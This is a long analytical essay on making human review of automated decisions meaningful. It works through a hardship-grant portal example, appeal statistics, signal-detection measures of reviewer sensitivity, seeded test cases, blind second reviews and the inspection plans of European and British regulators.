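In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Griffin and Stallman argue that the requirement doesn't mean a person must read each complaint. They point out that the Act's preamble makes complaint "systems", not individual complaints, subject to human review. They also think reading every complaint would do harm, because overworked and badly paid moderators would mostly confirm the software's decisions. They would prefer a smaller, better-trained staff to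 examine representative samples and correct the system.

Griffin and Stallman's practical objection is strong, but their reading of the law is less convincing. Article 20 applies the ban on purely automated means to "the decisions" on complaints, which is hard to reconcile with letting software settle a complaint that no person has seen. They also make an exception for people who lose their whole account, who they think should generally be able to appeal to a human and communicate with them. A refused hardship grant is closer to a lost account than to a hidden comment, so even by their argument the portal's appeals should go to a person.

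### The deadline, the answer and similar cases

A month is too long to wait for someone whose rent is due on Friday. The agency should answer urgent appeals within a few working days. It could also pay part of the grant while the applicant waits, although it would lose some of this money when appeals fail.

The answer should address what the applicant wrote. She can't tell from "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" whether anyone opened the insurer's letter. If the agency still refuses, it should say why the new evidence didn't change the result and where she can go next.

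If she wins, the agency has to pay the grant, and it also has to correct the income figure in her file and remove any fraud flag that came from it, or her next application may fail for the same reason. Staff can then use the decision record to search for other applicants whose insurance payments the software counted as wages. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring this. When a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and must take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. The ICO only advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change challenged decisions, because frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system.

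### How many people appeal and how many win

Platforms reverse many of the decisions users challenge. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved, or 39.1%. The platforms reported these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the complaints.

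The rate also depends on what counts as an appeal. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 3,255 approved appeals, 2,960 rejected ones and 1,441 duplicates. The company gives its approval rate as 43%, but without the duplicates it would be 52%.

Users can also take complaints to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Courthouse News. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that it overturned 52% of content removals where it could examine the content. But more than 7,300 disputes ended in a default decision for the user because the platform had not handed over the content. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes weekly messages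 from frustrated users who had formally won their disputes without anyone judging whether the platform was right.

These figures cover only the people who complained. They are probably a small minority of those affected, given that YouTube alone once removed 1.16 billion comments in three months, according to Griffin and Stallman. In American health insurance, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against the refusals its doctors signed in bulk.

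The Dutch survey helps to explain why people don't appeal. In April 2025, 37% of 1,480 respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Most said they knew of it. But PPC Land reports that 37% also believed in a right the researchers had made up, "not to be treated by a computer", so recognising a right on a list is weak evidence that someone could use it.

Nineteen percent of respondents had experienced a harmful decision that the organisation couldn't explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation and 39% complained to nobody. Among those who complained to nobody, 31% didn't know they could complain and 27% didn't know where or how. A better notice could fix both problems. Another 18% saw no point in complaining.

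Regulators are a doubtful fallback. Only 5% of the Dutch respondents who had received such a decision contacted Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In Britain, critics have accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

An 80% success rate on appeal does not mean that 80% of the original decisions were wrong. People choose whether to appeal, and those who can document a clear mistake have the most reason to do so. Some also win because they supply a new fact, even though the first decision was reasonable on the information available.

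On the portal, let W be the number of wrong refusals and R the number of correct ones. Let a be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, s the share of their appeals that succeed, and b the share of correctly refused people who appeal. If the correctly refused always lose, the success rate is

(W × a × s) / (W × a + R × b).

The portal has 60 wrong refusals and 240 correct ones a week. Suppose 10% of the wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them win. If 1% of the correctly refused also appeal, and all of them lose, 57% of all appeals succeed. If 10% of the correctly refused appeal and lose, the success rate falls to 16%. The model's error rate among refusals is 20% in both cases. A manager could raise the success rate by discouraging hopeless appeals, without making the model any worse.

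Successful appeals give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, as long as the second decisions are right and don't depend on new facts. To estimate the total, the agency has to check a random sample that includes people who never appealed.

### What appeals can do for the 60

If no reviewer catches the 60 wrong refusals and 10% of the people affected appeal, the agency gets six appeals. At an 80% success rate, it corrects about five refusals and leaves 55 in place, which adds up to about 2,860 over a year.

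The 10% appeal rate is an assumption, and it is twice what Cigna expected. If 44% appealed, as in the Dutch survey, the agency would correct about 21 refusals and leave 39 in place. Even if all 60 people appealed, 12 would lose, and the other 48 would get their money late.

Appeals also take more staff time per corrected error than reviewing refusals before they are sent. If one in ten of the 300 applicants refused each week appeals, the agency has 30 cases. At half an hour each, they take 15 hours and produce about five corrections, or one every three hours. Reviewing all 300 refusals beforehand takes 60 hours. Even if reviewers catch only half of the errors, they make one correction every two hours, and the applicants concerned never receive a wrong refusal. Appeals therefore can't replace review before the decision.

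### Designing for appeals from the start

Some things an appeal needs, such as reasons for each score and a record of what the software read, are hard to add later. The ICO recommends choosing a system with an audit trail of the main decision points. The Dutch draft similarly calls for organisations to choose explanation techniques and plan how staff will use them before a system goes into service. According to the draft, good explanations should save some work, since people who understand the criteria are less likely to file hopeless objections.

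Giving people reasons can mean giving up a more accurate model. Suppose the agency could buy an opaque model that gives no reasons but wrongly refuses 50 people a week, while its explainable model wrongly refuses 60. Appeals against the explainable model correct only about five of those errors, leaving about 55, so the opaque model would be better if reasons were useful only for appeals.

But reviewers can use reasons too, as the law school test experiment showed. If the portal's reviewers caught errors at the same rates as the experiment's participants, they would miss about 32 wrong refusals with the explainable model and 36 with the opaque one. The test questions were very different from grant applications, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an agency shouldn't judge the value of explanations by appeals alone. In the EU, if the agency can't explain its automated refusals,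 it may not be able to use the opaque model for them.

A more serious objection is that appeals make the affected person do the agency's work. She has to understand the notice, find a document and write an argument, often while looking for money to pay the rent. People who have help or are used to dealing with officials will manage this more easily, so an agency that corrects only what people complain about may improve the portal mainly for them.

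The agency can reduce this burden by letting applicants dispute a figure with one click, accepting appeals by phone, and requesting missing documents itself where it has permission. When a successful appeal reveals a software error, such as counting insurance payments as wages, the agency should find the other applicants affected and pay them without waiting for them to appeal.

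## Testing whether the review works

Appeals reveal only a few wrong refusals, so an agency has to test its reviewers' work directly. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For the example portal, that means counting each week how many of the 60 wrong refusals the reviewers stop and how many of the 240 correct ones they overturn.

The agency can use five tests, starting with the cheapest. If the logs show that reviewers never opened half of the files, the agency can fix that before paying for an experiment.

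### Time per case and unopened files

The portal records when a reviewer opened each case and when she decided it. If it also logs which documents she opened, an analyst can find out in a day how many refusals were sent without anyone opening the bank statement, and how many were decided too quickly for anyone to have read it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests finding out how long a proper review takes by going through the process several times with reviewers, using made-up data if necessary.

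The analyst should look at the shortest review times as well as the average. In the hard winter, the average of six minutes looked reasonable, but 350 refusals got less than two seconds of review each.

Logs can prove that a review didn't happen, but not that it did. A file may stay open for 12 minutes while the reviewer is on the phone, and an experienced reviewer may need only three minutes for a clear case. Staff who know that managers count opened documents may also open them without reading them.

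### Overrides by reviewer and by group

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes counting overrides as a simple starting point for further investigation. Counting takes little extra work because it uses the same logs. If one reviewer overturns 2% of refusals and her colleague 15%, their agency should find out why. The comparison is fair only if the portal assigns cases at random, because a reviewer who gets all the foreign bank statements should have a different rate.

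The agency should also compare groups of applicants. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to its draft guidance, includes a warning about reviewers who follow the algorithm only for some groups. Suppose half of the 300 applicants are over 40, and reviewers overturn 14% of their refusals but only 6% of the younger applicants'. The overall rate is still an ordinary 10%. Reviewers may be considering older applicants' cases more carefully, or the model may make more mistakes about them, and the counts can't show which. An analyst who compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm.

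The agency may not know some characteristics, such as ethnicity, and it shouldn't guess them. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that the British regulator's audits found recruitment tools that inferred gender or ethnicity from names or application text without an appropriate basis.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose reviewers A and B each decide the same 300 recommended refusals, and each overturns 30. Reviewer A overturns 18 wrong refusals and 12 correct ones. Reviewer B doesn't read the files and overturns 10% at random, so on average B overturns 6 wrong refusals and 24 correct ones.

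Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed partly to study radar operators, can tell these reviewers apart. Overturning a wrong refusal is a hit, and overturning a correct one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer overturns, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

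d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 30% gives −0.52, 10% gives −1.28 and 5% gives −1.64. Reviewer A's sensitivity is therefore −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1, and reviewer B's is −1.28 + 1.28, or 0.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned (hits) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
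| Correct refusals overturned (false alarms) | 12 of 240 (5%) | 24 of 240 (10%) |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | About 1.1 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 60 − 18 + 12 = 54 | 60 − 6 + 24 = 78 |

Someone who confirmed all 300 refusals would leave 60 wrong decisions, and reviewer B leaves more than that. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show how good a review is. If the agency required reviewers to overturn at least 10% of refusals, reviewer B could comply without opening a file.

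Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a reviewer tells wrong refusals from correct ones, but not how readily she acts on her doubts. Reviewers with the same rates as those in the law school test experiment would have a d′ of about 1.2, close to reviewer A's, but they would overturn about 54 refusals instead of 30. They would leave 31 wrong refusals in place instead of 42, and wrongly approve 26 people instead of 12. If a wrong refusal costs £2,000 and a wrong approval £500, their errors would cost about £75,000 a week and reviewer A's £90,000. Reviewer A needs encouragement to act when she has a doubt, for instance by phoning the applicant, and probably doesn't need more training in reading bank statements.

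The formula assumes that reviewers' impressions of wrong and correct refusals follow bell curves of equal width. It also gives no finite answer if a reviewer catches none or all of the errors, so analysts often add half a case to each count. Its main practical limit is that it requires knowing which refusals were wrong, which a real agency, unlike the one in the invented example, has to find out.

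### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a recommendation known to be wrong, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch the error. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests repeating this test regularly and compares it to mystery shopping, in which a company sends pretend customers to its own shops.

To make a test case, the portal's staff could take an old application from someone who clearly qualified, replace the personal details and introduce one mistake the software might make, such as adding a zero to the savings or counting an insurance payment as wages. The portal then recommends refusal, but the reviewer should approve the application. The agency also needs test cases in which refusal is correct, or known correct refusals from real files. Otherwise, a reviewer who overturned every recommendation would get a perfect score.

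Reviewers spend two hours a week on ten seeded cases. If each case takes another half hour to prepare, 100 cases over ten weeks require 70 hours of work, which costs £2,800 at £40 an hour.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have shifted the result, runs from about 22% to 40%. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, reviewers stop between 13 and 24 of the 60 wrong refusals each week. For a single reviewer who catches 15 of 50, the interval is wider, from 19% to 44%, so the test is a poor way to rank two colleagues. With 400 cases and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%.

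The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the design of the test. Planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. Seeding also changes how often reviewers see errors. If a better model made only three errors in 300 refusals, ten seeded cases would make errors about four times as common, and reviewers would probably be more alert than usual. The test would then overstate how well they normally catch errors, but the added alertness is also a reason to keep seeding permanently. Respondents to the Dutch consultation recommended control questions to keep the work from becoming routine.

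The agency should never plant a wrong recommendation in a real person's application, because a reviewer who missed it would refuse someone who qualifies. It also has to make sure the portal doesn't pay grants to invented applicants. It should add two hours of staff time for the test instead of taking them from real cases.

Reviewers would behave more naturally if they didn't know about the tests, but those who found out might reasonably feel that their employer had tricked them. The agency can tell reviewers that it uses test cases, roughly how many, and what it does with the results, without identifying the cases. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The agency should therefore give individual results to the reviewer as feedback, report only the combined results to managers, and use neither in decisions about pay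 or discipline.

### A second decision without the recommendation

A second person can look for errors that nobody thought to plant by deciding a random sample of real applications without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the sample contained only recommended refusals, she would know what the model had recommended. The agency can avoid this by mixing 50 recommended refusals with the 50 approvals it already samples each week, which takes ten more hours. When she and the first reviewer disagree, a senior caseworker examines the whole file and makes the final decision. The agency should do all this before it sends the refusal notices, because it has to correct any mistake it finds.

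This test measures hits and false alarms on real cases and shows how often the model is wrong. But only about ten of 50 recommended refusals would be wrong. If the first reviewer caught three of those ten, the 95% interval for the share caught would run from 11% to 60%. Matching the precision of the 100 seeded cases would take about ten weeks and 100 extra hours.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers can mean little, because they can agree often by chance. Two people who each refused four out of five applicants at random would agree in 68% of cases. Disagreement also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. If the second reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, her errors will cause about five disputes in every 50 refusals.

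The hardest errors to detect are those that both reviewers make. For example, a bank statement won't show either reviewer that an applicant's savings are for a funeral. If both refuse the application, the case never reaches the senior caseworker, and the agency counts the refusal as correct. The senior caseworker should also examine some cases on which the reviewers agree, and phone those applicants.

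### Withholding the recommendation at random

The last test measures how the recommendation influences reviewers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly having a reviewer decide a case without the algorithm. If the portal chooses those cases at random, the agency can compare the decisions with those made using the algorithm.

Each week, the portal could move 50 of the 300 recommended refusals into a separate queue with the 50 sampled approvals. Reviewers would see the form and documents there but nothing from the model. Suppose that after eight weeks they have refused 75% of the 400 recommended refusals in the separate queue and 90% of the 2,000 in the ordinary queue. The two groups of applicants are alike except for chance, so the difference of 15 percentage points (with an interval of about 11 to 19) must come from how the reviewers handled them. About 15 more of every 100 people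 the model recommends refusing would have received a grant if their cases had gone into the separate queue.

A result like this helps show whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score, the key phrase in the SCHUFA judgment. It doesn't show who was right, because some of those 15 people may not qualify. The mix of cases could also explain part of the difference. Reviewers in the separate queue see many more applicants who qualify, and the experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that the mix affects people's judgment. The agency should establish the correct answer for a sample from each queue before drawing conclusions.

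The test takes little extra reviewing time, because a person has to decide every recommended refusal anyway. It requires software that can hide the model's output, which the agency should demand before it signs the contract. Applicants in the separate queue could lose out if the reviewer misses something the model had spotted. To protect them, the portal can show the reviewer the output after she records her decision and let her change it before the notice goes out. The agency then compares only first decisions, so reviewers must record one in the ordinary queue too.

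### What to do with a bad result

Before managers see any figures, they should write down what result would make them act, because they can explain away almost any result afterwards. They might decide to act if the whole interval for seeded cases is below 50%. A result of 30 out of 100 meets that condition, because the upper end of its interval is 40%.

If reviewers caught 30% of the wrong refusals, 42 households a week wrongly got nothing, or 420 during a ten-week test. The agency's most urgent duty is to reopen those cases, and it should start with the kinds of error that reviewers missed most often.

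The agency then has to find out why reviewers missed the errors. If they rushed, it needs more staff or fewer cases. If they had time but didn't open the documents, it should change the screen. If they read everything and still missed the errors, they may need training or information that isn't in the file. After any change, the agency should repeat the test with new cases. An increase from 30 to 45 errors caught out of 100 would be encouraging, but the true improvement could be anywhere from 2 to 28 percentage points.

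Narrowing the model's use is sometimes better. If most of the missed errors involve foreign bank statements, the portal can send applications that include them to a person without scoring them. The agency could also use the model only to approve applicants, and treat everyone else as undecided. The same 300 people would reach the reviewers, but without a recommendation to refuse them. Reviewers would still know that the model hadn't approved these applicants, so this might help less than it seems.

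If the agency can't or won't make the review real, it should admit that the decision is automated. A British agency could then apply the safeguards, an option the ICO gives employers. In the EU, Rijo explains, an organisation that makes automated decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. A public agency there with no law authorising automatic refusals would probably have to stop them. Even where the law allows it, this is a poor solution for a hardship grant, because appeals would leave most wrong refusals in place.

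Withdrawing the model is the last resort. Reviewing every application by hand would take nearly seven reviewers, and reviewers also make mistakes without the model. If they were wrong in 10% of cases, they would wrongly refuse about 73 of the 725 applicants who qualify, compared with 42 when reviewer A checks the model. Before withdrawing the model to improve accuracy, the agency should test how well its staff decide without it. But if the agency has no legal basis for automatic refusals and can't provide a real review, it has to stop using the model to refuse people, however accurate it is.

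### Checking the overseers too

The people who test the reviewers can fail too. An analyst might plant only easy errors because her manager wants a good result. The manager might ignore a problem found in the group comparison because fixing it would be expensive.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar who contributed to the framework by Gaube and colleagues, argues that institutions should expect human oversight to fail sometimes and build in checks that limit the damage, an approach Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". Overseers may lack the necessary skill, or their incentives may conflict with the interests of the people they should protect. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because, with elections and courts, they don't have to rely on every official being honest and competent.

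At the agency, the person who designs the seeded cases would not manage the reviewers, and someone outside the department would draw the random samples. Publishing the catch rate and its interval would let others question them. Respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested that an organisation's data protection officer could help supervise human review from within. They also wanted larger organisations to make a named senior person responsible for algorithmic decisions, and to train managers as well as reviewers.

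In practice, the agency needs a few people with different interests who can see the same evidence, such as an auditor, a regulator and the applicants themselves. This answers the objection that checking never ends because every checker needs another checker.

A stronger objection is that distrusting reviewers can make their work worse. Reviewers who feel that managers are watching for mistakes may stop using their judgment and choose whatever is easiest to defend, which is usually the model's recommendation. That risk is greatest if the checks apply only to the most junior staff. Respondents to the consultation warned against shifting responsibility to individual reviewers when errors often result from broader choices. Distrust is easier to accept if managers' decisions about caseloads, cut-off scores and suppliers get the same scrutiny.

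### What regulators will inspect

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's national data protection authorities work together, announced on 11 November 2026 that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in recruitment. National authorities that choose to join will examine how employers that use automated screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to personal data. The action will start during 2027. The EDPB has published reports on the results of earlier actions, according to its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*.

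Nobody outside the Board knows yet what the authorities will ask. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a compliance company's blog post from 3 December 2026, notes that the common method has not yet been published and may be a questionnaire or an audit guide. Depending on the country, an authority might only gather facts or might open an investigation. Privacy Track advises employers to collect evidence of what reviewers actually do, including how often they depart from recommendations, how long they take, and whether they can see the underlying data.

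The advice is sensible, but an employer that followed only the part about override rates could not tell reviewer A from reviewer B. Seeded cases and blind second reviews would give it much better evidence. Including the right of access also matters, because a candidate who asks whether software rejected her should get an answer that matches the employer's logs.

In an August 2025 letter, the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked the Dutch tax authority for a plan to test its automated selection tools against four of the regulator's conditions for such tools. The four include periodic checks for discrimination and meaningful human involvement before any significant consequences.

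In Britain, the ICO has written to 16 organisations that it believed were using automated decisions in recruitment. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that these organisations have since committed to improving their practices. The ICO's AI strategy also commits it to seeking assurance from central government departments that they use automated decisions fairly, with appropriate oversight and monitoring.

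The ICO's draft impact assessment, which weighs the costs and benefits of its new guidance, cites a survey of organisations that use AI. In the survey, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the ICO's own work on recruitment suggests that such claims can be wrong. The ICO considered an option that involved both specifying which stages of automation involve meaningful human involvement and reviewing technical measures that could help organisations comply. It judged that option difficult to deliver and chose to clarify the main concepts instead, so organisations will still have to work out how to prove that their review is real.

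The assessment estimates that reading the guidance will cost each organisation £111. It also lists fairness testing and record keeping as continuing costs, but it does not estimate them and attributes them mainly to the legislation. The portal's test with 100 seeded cases would cost £2,800, which is about 25 times the cost of reading the guidance but only slightly more than a week's pay for 60 hours of reviewing.

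An agency should keep its test results for years. According to the European Data Protection Board, the Dutch fine against Uber in 2026 concerned events between 2018 and 2022. A company in that position would have to show how its staff reviewed cases four to eight years earlier. Combined test results need not identify any applicant, so the agency can keep them long after it has deleted the bank statements.
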